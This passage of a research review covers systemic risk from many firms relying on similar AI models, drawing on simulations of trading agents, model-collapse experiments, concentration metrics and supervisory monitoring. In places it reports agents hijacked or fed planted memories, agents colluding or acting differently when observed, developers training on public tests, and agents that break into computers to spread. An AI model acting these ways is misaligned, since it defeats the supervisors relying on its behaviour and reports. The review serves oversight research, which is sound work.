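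Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building such a combined algorithm is always practical, since someone would have to collect each firm's data or even ask every hiring manager for an opinion. Competing firms may not want to share what they know. Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm with new information can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But in the nurse example, a hospital that returns to its own ranking gets a slightly worse nurse on average, so competition alone would not end the monoculture there.

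A combined algorithm can also recreate a single point of failure. If all the firms get their scores from one service, an outage or a faulty update affects them all, even if many algorithms contribute to the score. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) warn that a long outage at HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software, could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

Combining algorithms can make decisions more accurate on average, but firms that share the combined algorithm also share its remaining mistakes. If the three banks all follow a majority vote of their independent algorithms, each wrongly refuses 2.8% of reliable borrowers instead of 10%. All three banks refuse the same 2.8%, however, whereas only 0.1% are refused by all three when the banks decide separately. The banks could instead approve anyone whom at least one algorithm approves. This would bring the share of reliable borrowers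 refused by all three back to 0.1%, but 27.1% of unreliable borrowers could then borrow from all three banks, not just from those whose own algorithms made the mistake.

### From single decisions to interacting agents

In these hiring models, one firm's decision affects the next only by removing a candidate from the pool. Agents that trade or buy supplies also change prices and stock levels, and other agents react to those changes.

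The argument about fixed places only partly carries over. A fixed number of jobs determines how many people go without one, because each job goes to one person. In the saline example, a fixed supply didn't determine how many hospitals ran short, because some could take more than they needed. A mixed group also did worse than a uniform one in that example, so the case for variety doesn't automatically carry over either.

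Competition may also fail to make AI agents choose differently, as Hedden and Raghavan expect it to do for decision-makers who share an algorithm. They argue that drug companies using the same algorithm would not all pursue the same compound, since only one can patent it. This requires the companies to act differently when they have an incentive to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this in coordination games by separating the similarity that language models show by default from the similarity they adopt in response to incentives. The models' choices stayed alike even when the game rewarded different ones, whereas people's choices diverged.

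Markets can sometimes lead agents to make different choices even if the agents don't plan to differ. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an artificial freight market where language models act as the shippers and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part. For example, if every agent picks the same haulier and the rules let it raise its price or turn work away, some agents may go elsewhere. A test of the agents' first choices would show how similar those choices were, but not whether they would stay similar as the market responded.

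## Can regulators lower the risk by changing the mix of models?

Regulators could lower some systemic risks by changing the mix of models, but what they should vary depends on the type of failure. In simulations, having more providers limits the damage when one provider's model goes wrong, but does almost nothing when agents on different models follow the same rule for when to sell. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, theory and small experiments.

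### What can vary, and how to count it

Organisations can differ in more than their choice of provider. Ten hospitals, for example, could use triage products with different base models or different training data. They could also write different prompts, install updates on different dates, or act differently on the same triage score.

Staggering updates can limit the harm from a faulty one without requiring a second vendor. If all ten hospitals install a faulty update on Monday, all ten lose their triage model at once. If two hospitals install it each day and the fault shows within a day, only two lose it. However, the last hospitals to update also wait longer for security fixes.

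Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology, expresses a mix as the number of equally common models that would be just as diverse. If each model m has a share wₘ of the total, then

D = exp(−Σ wₘ ln wₘ)

For three vendors with 50%, 30% and 20% of the hospitals, the sum is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, and D is e^1.03, or 2.8. The concentration index was 2.6 effective suppliers for the same shares, because it gives less weight to small vendors.

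Like the concentration index, Hill-Shannon diversity counts two nearly identical models as two separate models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead proposes measuring how much models differ in the ways they can be broken, since a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may inherit the larger model's weaknesses.

### Models that learn from each other's output

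Developers increasingly train new models on data that includes text written by AI. Repeated many times, this can cause knowledge collapse, a decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. Hodel and West (2025) tested whether a group of different models would be less prone to this than a single model in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*.

The researchers started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among them. Each copy trained on its own part and then wrote continuations of passages from it. They pooled and shuffled the continuations from all the models, divided them equally again, and used them to train the models for the next round. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

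| Models | Training text per model | Over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 tokens | Best at first, then declined quickly |
| 2 | 400,000 tokens | Good at first, then declined quickly |
| 4 | 200,000 tokens | Best average |
| 16 | 50,000 tokens | Worst at first, then improved |

A token is a word or part of a word. The pattern was the same for two families of model, OPT and GPT-2.

Adding models did not always help, because each one had less text to learn from. With sixteen models, each began with so little text that poor results in the early rounds lowered their average. But a model in a group can learn something new from the output of models trained on different articles, while a model on its own can only relearn its own mistakes. This advantage grew with each round. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, and four did best over ten. When Hodel and West used models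 nearly three times as large, sixteen did best over ten rounds.

The result seems to depend on diversity among the models, not just on each model training on less machine-written text when the text is split. A single model declined about as much when it had less text, and adding a second identical model didn't prevent the decline. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model worked better than pairing two models from the same family.

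Regulators can't use this experiment to set a target number of models. The best number depended on the models' size and how many rounds were counted, and nobody knows how many rounds the real internet has been through. The models were also tiny by current standards. Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with original text in each round narrowed the gap between one model and many, but barely changed which number was best. The experiment is evidence that different training data can slow a gradual decline, but it is weaker evidence that any particular number of models is safe.

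### Many advisers with the same risk rules

A market can also fail within days. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage ordinary investors' savings. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli matched the similarity of their opinions to estimates for real language models.

Each agent assesses 20 large American companies, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk and trades. Its trades move prices, which feed into the next day's risk check. The other price movements come from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, which the simulation rearranges in blocks. Half the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. In the standard set-up, agents manage 5% of the market and one provider serves 80.5% of them, matching the leading chatbot's share of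 worldwide use in September 2026.

The agents' opinions are equivalent to those of only about 2.0 independent investors, no matter how many clients there are. An even spread across a very large number of providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because different providers' models partly agree.

Kohli then measured extreme selling, which is how far the agents' own trades push down the whole market over five days in the worst 1% of cases. Kohli tested each change below with the same clients and underlying price movements as the standard set-up.

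| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| More personalised opinions | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
| A circuit breaker on agents' trades | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The circuit breaker limits agents to 10% of a normal day's trading volume once their combined trades pass 20%. Used alone, it was active on about 15% of days. Combined with the other two measures, it was active on only 0.7% of days, because there was less simultaneous selling. Adding ten equal providers and more personalised opinions made no further difference.

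The three measures together had no measurable cost for clients, but the estimates are imprecise. Across 14 variations of the simulation, the effect on clients ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of nearly 3%, and none was clearly different from zero. The reduction in extreme selling was much more stable, between 59% and 70%.

The best remedy also depended on the risk rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, giving clients different targets cut extreme selling by 65%, and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, while different thresholds made no clear difference.

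### Why more providers didn't help

An agent that prefers one company to another sells shares in the second to buy shares in the first. If a million agents have the same preference, the two share prices move a lot, but little money leaves the market. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, and in this simulation the risk rules make them do so.

However, the simulation assigns risk rules to clients without regard to their provider. Changing providers therefore changes opinions about companies but not the risk rules, and this design accounts for much of the zero effect. If real agents let the language model decide when to reduce risk, changing providers could also change the rule. Testing this would require giving several providers' models the same falling market and comparing when they sell.

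The simulation also has no bonds, and no other traders who might anticipate the agents' sales or buy when prices fall too far. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or 2.5 with the three measures in place, although the 2.5 figure comes from three runs and the true effect could be close to zero. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they had sold early and then started to buy back.

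### When more providers do help

Kohli also gave agents five days of false, pessimistic information. The market fell by as much as 1.05% when the information reached only the provider with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. But when it reached every provider, the fall was about the same with ten equal providers (1.28%) as with one dominant provider (1.22%). The three trading measures cut the 1.22% fall to 0.64%.

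This helps to settle an apparent conflict with Nagaraj and Lee's call to limit dependence on any one foundation model. The two conclusions apply to different failures. Nagaraj and Lee's theory assumes a fault in the shared model, whereas in Kohli's standard runs no model is faulty and the danger comes from many agents following ordinary rules at once.

| Failure | What to vary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
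| One provider's model goes wrong | Providers | Kohli's simulation; Nagaraj and Lee's theory |
| Every model receives the same false report | Risk rules and speed of trading | Kohli's simulation |
| Agents follow the same selling rule | Risk rules and speed of trading | Kohli's simulation |
| Models decline as they train on AI output | Training data | Hodel and West's experiment |
| A fault passes from agent to agent | Links and passwords | Nagaraj and Lee's theory |

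### What real capital flows add

*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) uses real data on investment in the shares of 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. For each country, it measures how closely changes in investors' positions had followed a global benchmark over the previous two years. After US monetary policy tightened unexpectedly, more money left the countries where investors had followed the benchmark more closely, but only when markets were already very volatile.

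They conclude that regulators should protect the diversity of models instead of limiting the size of the sector, and that slowing markets down would not address the main problem. Kohli's results seem to contradict both claims. Extreme selling rose from 0.62% to 2.16% as the agents' share of the market grew from 1% to 15%, and slower trading reduced it.

The two studies' findings are closer than they appear, because Toledo and colleagues measured whether investors moved together, not whether they used the same model. Investors with different models but the same risk rule would look alike in their data, as would human investors who copied each other. Their result therefore supports concern about simultaneous trading, but it doesn't show that AI caused it or that having more model providers would prevent it. The result also depends heavily on the 2008–09 crisis, without which the estimated effect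 was slightly larger but no longer statistically significant.

### An index of fragility

A supervisor who worries about simultaneous selling could measure it directly. Kohli proposes an index with four ingredients:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ)

Here Y is how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the typical size of the agents' combined daily trades as a share of market volume. The feedback term, κ, measures how much more selling results from the price falls that agents cause. If Y is 1, σ is 1.2%, q is 4% and κ is 0.05, the index is about 25. If the agents' combined trades become four times as large, the index doubles to about 51.

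Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely varying numbers of providers, risk rules and shares of AI trading. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each economy's five years and used it to forecast extreme selling in the second half. In economies not used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56% of the variation in extreme selling, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and the concentration of providers explained none. The typical forecast was off by 0.39 percentage points, compared with a median outcome of 0.87 percentage points.

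The feedback term did not improve the forecasts, so a supervisor could start with a version of the index that leaves it out. A bigger problem is that the index uses the same square-root relationship between trades and prices as the simulation, so it had a good chance of working in these economies. Real trading data would provide a harder test.

### Measuring trades without seeing them

A supervisor needs the combined trades of all the agents to calculate q, but platforms can't freely share their clients' trades. Kohli's solution relies on the supervisor needing only the total.

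Each platform adds up its own clients' trades. In a simple version, two platforms then agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. If their totals are 120 and −50 and the secret number is 1,000, they send the supervisor 1,120 and −1,050. Neither figure is useful alone, but they add up to the correct total of 70. The system also adds a little random noise so nobody can work out one client's trades from the published total.

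The same method can measure how alike the agents' trades are. Each platform first rescales every client's trades so that their typical size is 1. If S is the sum over all N clients on one day, then

effective number = N² / average of S²

If 100 clients trade independently, their buying and selling mostly cancel and S² averages 100, so the effective number is 100. If all 100 always trade in the same direction, S is 100 or −100, S² is 10,000, and the effective number is 1.

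The noise matters less as the number of clients grows. With ten million clients, a circuit breaker that used the noisy total worked as well as one that used the exact figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise triggered it on an extra 23% of days. The method assumes that platforms report honestly and can tell which trades an AI agent made. The total alone would not reveal whether a platform had left out some of those trades.

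### Why firms don't diversify on their own

Suppose nine hospitals use a triage model that fails on 1% of days, and a tenth can choose either that model or a different one that fails on 1.2%. If it chose the different model, it would have less than one extra day of failure a year, and ambulances could go there on the three or four days a year when the other nine lost their model. This would mainly benefit the other hospitals' patients, so the tenth hospital has little reason to choose the different model. Toledo and colleagues describe diversity as a public good for this reason.

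Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, suggest further reasons why investment firms converge. The best data are available to everyone, and AI lets rivals copy a new strategy quickly. Employees also risk their careers less by picking a standard model that disappoints than by picking an unusual one that fails. These explanations are plausible, but the paper's figures on convergence come from simulations, so they don't show that real portfolios have converged.

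In a related result, Nagaraj and Lee prove that the firms with the widest reach fall furthest short of the level of prevention that is best for the group, because each firm considers the harm that comes back to itself but ignores the harm that spreads to others. Suppose a fault at an AI provider spreads to each of ten hospitals with strength 0.1, and nothing spreads back. The total expected harm to the hospitals then equals the harm to the provider, so the provider would choose only half the best level of prevention. A hospital that passes nothing on would choose the right level. This result supports a minimum standard for widely used providers, which may be easier to enforce than a rule about everyone's choice of model.

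### Caps and surcharges

A concentration cap would limit any one model's share of a market. In the earlier example of hidden suppliers, vendor A's model served seven of the ten hospitals and B's served three. A 40% cap would force three hospitals to leave A. If they all moved to a third model, a fault unique to A would affect four hospitals instead of seven.

The cap would do much less about mistakes that the models share. With an error correlation of 0.4, it would raise the effective number of models only from 1.3 to 1.7. If the third model were worse, failing on 2% of days instead of 1%, the cap would also raise the average number of failures per day across the ten hospitals from 0.10 to 0.13.

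A surcharge would let a popular model keep spreading, but its provider or users would pay more as it did. Nagaraj and Lee's theory of deliberate attacks gives a reason to charge more as a model spreads. Suppose an attacker gains $10,000 from each firm it reaches. Breaking into a single firm costs $5,000, and breaking into a model that many firms share costs $1 million, including the risk of punishment. The shared model becomes the better target once more than 100 firms use it.

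Above that point, attackers in the theory try harder as the number of users grows. Doubling the users doubles both the chance of an attack and the damage it does, so expected harm rises fourfold. A flat charge per user would therefore be too low for the largest models. This calculation assumes equal security, but a large provider can afford better security than a small one. If breaking into the shared model cost $2 million, the model would become the better target only when it had more than 200 users.

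A surcharge on a bank usually requires it to hold extra capital, which can absorb losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because money held in reserve can't undo an irreversible action. A surcharge on AI would instead have to change firms' choices or pay for prevention.

A gentler option, suggested by Hodel and West, is to subsidise specialised models that use less common training data. They compare this to the American tax exemption for credit unions, which helps keep different kinds of lender in business.

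### Reported ratios and separate systems

Meng and Chen propose that important financial institutions report a "model diversity ratio". They also suggest a tax on pairs of firms whose trades are more similar than a set limit allows. If the limit were a correlation of 0.5, two firms with a correlation of 0.7 would pay tax on the excess of 0.2. The tax would discourage copying, but it would also fall on two funds that both sold shares in a company after discovering the same fraud. A firm could also owe more because another firm had copied it.

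A reported ratio would be easier to try, but it has to measure the right thing. In Kohli's simulations, a ratio that counted providers would have given a supervisor no information about extreme selling. Toledo and colleagues suggest that supervisors extend their existing reviews of each firm's models to compare models across firms. Supervisors would need information about how the models behave, which is harder to get than a list of suppliers.

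Dividing agents into separate blocks gives little protection if an attacker can enter every block. To make that harder, Nagaraj and Lee want the blocks to have separate passwords and suppliers as well as separate networks.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, apply the same idea to oversight. They propose several layers of monitoring software, from different vendors and with independent designs, so that one attack can't disable them all. But they also want standard libraries of monitoring components that many firms could use. A fault in a popular component would then affect many firms' monitors at once. They illustrate the framework with earlier research on market manipulation, but haven't tested it as a whole.

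### How diversity rules can go wrong

Models from different developers can still share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that programmers had written independently from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent. The tests described earlier suggest the same is true of language models, so a rule that only counts developers could create false confidence.

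More providers also mean more possible sources of failure. Suppose every AI provider has the same chance of sending out false information each year, regardless of its size. By Kohli's figures, a single provider serving every agent would cause a fall of about 1.25% per incident. Ten equal providers would have ten times as many incidents, each causing a fall of 0.19%, for a total of 1.9%. The total damage would be about 50% higher, but the worst single incident would be 85% smaller. A regulator would accept this trade only if large falls do disproportionate harm, as simultaneous failures at ten hospitals do.

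Firms may also all diversify in the same way. Suppose a rule requires each of ten hospitals to use three triage models and follow the majority, and they all choose the same three. If each model fails independently on 1% of days, the majority fails about one day in 3,400, and all ten hospitals then fail together. If each hospital instead used one model, with all three in use across the group, all ten would fail together only one day in a million, but each hospital would still lose its model on 1% of days. Compared with this arrangement, the rule makes each hospital much safer but a total breakdown about 300 times as likely. Spreading assets had a similar effect on Haldane and May's banks.

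Detailed rules can also narrow the choice of models. Meng and Chen cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that overly prescriptive diversity requirements could make firms more alike by restricting which algorithms they may use. Toledo and colleagues are similarly concerned that standard risk models and common stress scenarios, which make individual firms easier to inspect, push them towards the same decisions. They add that a cap on the whole AI trading sector could drive firms onto whichever platform survived.

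Toledo and colleagues also accept that a common model may price assets better in normal times, while the benefit of diversity appears mainly in a crisis. They recommend encouraging model diversity while markets are calm, because firms are most tempted then to copy whatever has worked recently. By the time a crisis begins, firms may already hold the same positions, and they can't all change them without selling together.

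Regulators can add some variety without adding another AI provider. Meng and Chen suggest compulsory exercises with the AI switched off, similar to the manual flying that airline pilots practise. In a hospital, nurses would regularly triage patients without AI, so the hospital would still have an alternative if every triage model on the market failed on the same day.

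## How can the whole be monitored over time?

A survey or joint test describes a group of models on one date. The group can change within weeks, as vendors release new models, firms switch suppliers and operators let their agents do more. Monitoring means repeating the same measurements so that a supervisor can notice when models grow more alike or more dependent on each other.

Financial supervisors have only begun to monitor interacting AI models as a group. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The Board found no direct measure of how AI models interact, so it could suggest only proxies,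 such as the number of institutions that use each model.

### What to record

The programme below combines indicators that the Board suggests with measures from the research described earlier. The delays are rough estimates.

| What to record | From whom | How often | Likely delay | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | Users who run rival models on the same recent cases | At each major release | Weeks, or months if the right answers emerge slowly | Harder test cases can make models look more alike |
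| Dependency network | Firms' contracts and vendors' lists of suppliers | Every quarter | Up to three months | Vendors may leave out their own suppliers |
| Usage shares | Model providers and cloud companies | Monthly | Weeks | Trivial and critical requests count the same |
| Authority given to agents | Permission settings and activity logs | Monthly, and after each change | Days or weeks | Written policies may lag behind what agents do |
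| Agent-to-agent traffic | Platforms that carry the messages | Continuously | Minutes or hours | Heavy traffic may have little influence on decisions |
| Incidents | Firms, providers and news reports | As they happen | Hours for an outage, months for a subtle error | More reports may only mean better reporting |

Measuring error correlation takes many test cases. Suppose two triage models are each wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, both are wrong on about 21 cases, and if it is 0.5, on about 26. Chance can easily move the count by four or five, so a supervisor could not tell whether a new release had made the models more alike. With 10,000 cases, the expected counts are 215 and 262, and the difference would stand out. If the provider still offers the old version, running it on the new cases too would show whether the model or the cases had changed.

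Changes in definitions can also distort a trend. The Board found that some firms describe an outside model they have modified as "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". If enough firms switched from the first label to the second between two surveys, dependence on outside suppliers would appear to fall.

Short surveys are easier to repeat. One authority in the Board's survey attributed its very high response rate to simple questions. The US Census Bureau asks businesses just two questions about AI, whether they use it now and whether they plan to within six months, and publishes the results every two weeks. But the answers don't show which model a firm uses, and the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly.

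Activity logs are a better source than policy documents for monitoring agents' authority. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking which tools an agent can use and which it does use, how often it acts, how large its orders are and how often people override it. These figures still need interpretation, because a falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped checking its work.

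### Minutes and months

According to the Bank of England's June minutes, the AI Consortium's workshop on contagion contrasted fast outages with slow errors that may be revealed only by comparing firms. In a hypothetical example, a triage model used at 100 hospitals normally misjudges about 20 patients a month at each, and a subtle fault raises this to 22. Each hospital's monthly count varies by four or five through chance, so no hospital would notice the increase. Across all the hospitals, the total rises from 2,000 to 2,200, while chance variation is only about 45 if the hospitals' ordinary errors are independent. If those errors are correlated, the total varies more and the fault takes longer to detect.

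A monitoring programme therefore has to handle both outages and slow errors. To respond to outages, it needs an automatic feed from providers and someone with the power to act immediately. To detect slow errors, it needs records from many firms in the same format and enough time to learn which decisions were wrong. The Board's survey suggests that most authorities lack what they need for either task.

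Members of the workshop also wanted supervisors to ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can deploy its agents safely. Another of the Consortium's workshops proposed four steps for unfamiliar failures: identify the type, detect it from observable signals, decide the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and apply controls prepared in advance. In the hospital example, the minimum evidence might be the model version and the patients' later diagnoses, and hospitals would have to start keeping these records before the fault appeared.

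### What incident reports can reveal

Consortium members suggested standardising AI incident reports so that firms could learn from each other's failures. The Financial Stability Board already has a common format, FIRE, for reporting operational and cyber incidents, and suggests using it for such incidents when they involve AI.

Standard reports could do more than count failures. If each one recorded how many agents a fault reached, a supervisor could estimate the branching ratio by turning round the earlier formula for the average size of an outbreak, which holds when the ratio is below 1:

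ratio = 1 − 1/(average outbreak size)

An average of five agents gives a ratio of 0.8. If the average rises to ten, the ratio is 0.9, and the group is closer to the point where large outbreaks become possible.

The estimate is rough because outbreak sizes vary widely. In the earlier example with four recipients and a 20% chance of passing on the fault, 100 incidents would usually give an estimate between about 0.7 and 0.85. Missing reports also bias the estimate. About 41% of faults in that example never leave the first agent, and firms might not report those. The remaining outbreaks have an average size of 7.8, which would give an estimate of 0.87 instead of the true 0.8.

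Reports that depend on financial losses would miss even more failures. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, attackers took control of the risk manager in a team of trading agents, but the median loss from a successful attack was zero. *TradeTrap*, another experiment in their survey, found that false information planted in an agent's memory persisted from one session to the next. A firm may therefore notice a failure long after its cause, so a useful report would give the date of the cause and the date the firm noticed the failure.

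Even complete records can leave the cause of a failure unclear. On the Who&When benchmark, a set of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### No herding measure for live trading agents

Ren and colleagues' November 2026 survey of trading agents shows that researchers have tried little of this monitoring. None of the studies they reviewed applies a market-level measure of herding to live trading by agents or records coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

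Suitable measures already exist. One, by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, takes the gap between the share of active traders who buy a particular stock and the average share who buy across all stocks, then subtracts the average gap that chance would produce. If nine of ten agents buy a stock when the average is 50%, the gap is 0.4. Chance would produce an average gap of about 0.12, so the measure is 0.28. If 90 of 100 agents buy, chance would produce an average gap of only 0.04, so the measure rises to 0.36.

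Ren and colleagues propose starting with public competitions such as Alpha Arena, the real-money trial by Nof1, because outsiders can verify the trades on a blockchain. This would be a useful test of the method, but six agents provide little information. Even if they chose sides independently and at random, all six would agree on one trade in 32 on average.

The measure also cannot distinguish copying from a shared reaction to the same news, so a supervisor would still need records of individual decisions. Ren and colleagues list five things that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: the inputs and their times, the stated reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete studies they reviewed record only three of these. Their survey covers published research, so trading firms may keep better records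 than these studies do. Some of the survey's classifications are also provisional.

### Indicators from ecology

Ecologists have long had to judge the health of whole systems from incomplete records. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, draws on this experience to propose a way of assessing risk from AI. It illustrates the method with three indicators derived from ecological models of populations and ecosystems.

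May's stability limit, a formula with roots in ecology, shows how an indicator for monitoring a group might work. The limit depends on how many links each member has and how strong those links are. A supervisor could track how close a group comes to the limit as its agents gain more connections, but there is no agreed way to measure the strength of a link between two AI agents.

The other comes from Crawley and Tanaka's model of agents that break into computers to run more agents. A monitor could divide the number of agents a group gains by the number it loses. In their example, this ratio is 0.5 for a group of 16, 0.78 for 100 and 0.94 for 300, and it reaches 1 at the threshold of about 463. A monitor tracking the ratio would see it approaching 1 well before the group reached that size. But the ratio is informative only for agents that spread by themselves, and in an ordinary company the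 number of agents grows because managers add them.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and the purchasing agents described earlier can illustrate it. Suppose they respond to each other once a day, and a share a of each day's deviation from normal orders carries over to the next:

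today's deviation = a × yesterday's deviation + new disturbance

If new disturbances have variance s², the long-run variance V satisfies V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²). The correlation between one day's deviation and the next equals a.

| Share carried over (a) | Days for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
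| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

When a equals 1, disturbances never die out. As agents come to rely more on each other, a supervisor should therefore see slower recovery, larger swings and more similarity between successive days, even while nothing has gone wrong.

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate. Daily order data would supply 50 in ten weeks, while an annual survey would need at least 30 years. Even 50 days of data would not reliably distinguish an a of 0.8 from one of 0.9.

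The warning also appears only when conditions shift slowly and gradually weaken the system's ability to recover. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe other routes to sudden change, which need not involve slower recovery beforehand. Random variation can push a stable system too far, conditions can change faster than the system can adjust, or a large shock can strike without build-up. A faulty update to a shared model is a large shock, so recovery times would give no warning of it. They are more useful when agents gradually become more responsive to each other.

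### Lakes, crashes and false alarms

The theory has worked in controlled conditions. Researchers gradually added fish-eating predators to a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed. Before the change, the variance of their measurements rose, as did the correlation between successive measurements.

Ordinary monitoring data have been much less useful. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of warning methods on plankton records from nine lakes. The best group of methods classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones correctly, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. One version of a machine-learning detector caught 92% of the critical transitions in monthly data but wrongly flagged 80% of the other records. At those rates, if five of 100 systems were approaching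 a transition, the detector would flag about 81 of the 100, and only about 6% of its alarms would be right.

Financial markets are a closer comparison for AI agents. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined crashes in five American and European stock markets, including the Dow Jones crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. None of the markets showed critical slowing down beforehand. Variability did rise, which the researchers attribute to increasingly strong random disturbances.

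A study of 115 years of Dow Jones data found 16 periods of strongly rising variability. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before lesser crises, and seven were not followed by a crisis. The count of successful warnings is generous, because it includes one that ended in May 1927, more than two years before the 1929 crash, and another that began more than four years before the crash of 2000. A supervisor who acted on such signals would often have acted unnecessarily or years too early.

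Financial data may contain other signals. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* looks for changes in the network through which information spreads. Flickering is when a system briefly shifts to a different state and returns before it changes for good, as when algae take over a coral reef for a season and then recede.

Researchers have begun to apply the slowing-down test to AI agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) compared groups with different values in a simulated society of language-model agents, and found that the correlation between successive rounds was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another. By the formula above, a disturbance would take about 46 rounds to halve in the first condition and 16 in the second. However, a steady rise or fall in the population can also produce correlations close to 1, and results from a simulated society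 may not apply to a deployed one.

Larger outside disturbances can cause a false alarm, because they increase variance even if the system recovers as quickly as ever. A change of measuring instrument can also increase variance and, for AI, so could a new model version or a new set of test questions. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of system that always show the warning signs although they have no critical transition.

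Monitoring can also miss an approaching tipping point. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, warning signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point. Even a real signal can come in a form nobody can use, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found for collapsing honey bee colonies.

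Measuring recovery after a known disturbance avoids some of these problems, because it depends less on the size of everyday disturbances. Provider outages can serve as the known disturbance. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in a working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. A supervisor could record how long these measures take to return to normal after each outage. If recovery took two hours in January and five in June, the supervisor would have a reason to investigate, though the June outage might have happened on a busier day.

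### Confidential data and silent updates

Firms may not want to share records that reveal their strategies or mistakes. Consortium members suggested that firms could report their systems' outputs voluntarily, but voluntary surveys leave out firms that decline. Kohli's method of adding up trades without revealing them works for totals, but it would not show whether two firms' models fail on the same cases, because that requires matching individual answers. A supervisor could instead send every firm the same invented cases and collect the answers, which would contain no client data.

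Providers can also update a model without telling its users. Ren and colleagues warn that a firm may therefore be running a different version from the one it tested. The firm could check by asking the model the same questions every week, but models often change their answers without any update. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, which Ren and colleagues review, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

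The firm therefore needs a baseline for how often a model repeats its answers when asked the same questions twice on one day. If 90% of the answers match on the same day, but only 75% match those from a month earlier, something has probably changed. The comparison would not identify the change, which could be in the model, the firm's own software or a document the system consults.

### When firms aim at the indicator

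An indicator can stop reflecting risk once firms have a reason to improve it. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that companies rearrange their decision processes to stay below regulatory thresholds, meeting the formal requirements without reducing the underlying risk. Paz bases the proposed remedies largely on research into student dropout, so the paper argues by analogy and provides little direct evidence about AI.

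This could happen with usage shares. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 important requests a day to model A, and a supervisor starts to penalise reliance on a single model. The bank could also send 1,000 trivial requests a day to model B. Its concentration index would then fall from 1 to 0.5, the same as if it relied equally on two suppliers, even though every important decision still depended on A. This would be harder to do if the index weighted each request by the harm a wrong answer would cause, but the bank would probably supply the weights.

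Error correlation has a similar weakness. If the test questions are public, developers can train on them, and the models' shared errors will disappear from the test but remain in actual use. Supervisors could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. They could also run several old questions alongside the new ones to check that the two sets give similar results.

Agents may behave differently when they are observed. In one simulated market in Ren and colleagues' survey, regulatory oversight reduced collusion between sellers, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. It is therefore useful to compare what agents do during an announced inspection with records of their ordinary trading.

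### Monitors with the same blind spots

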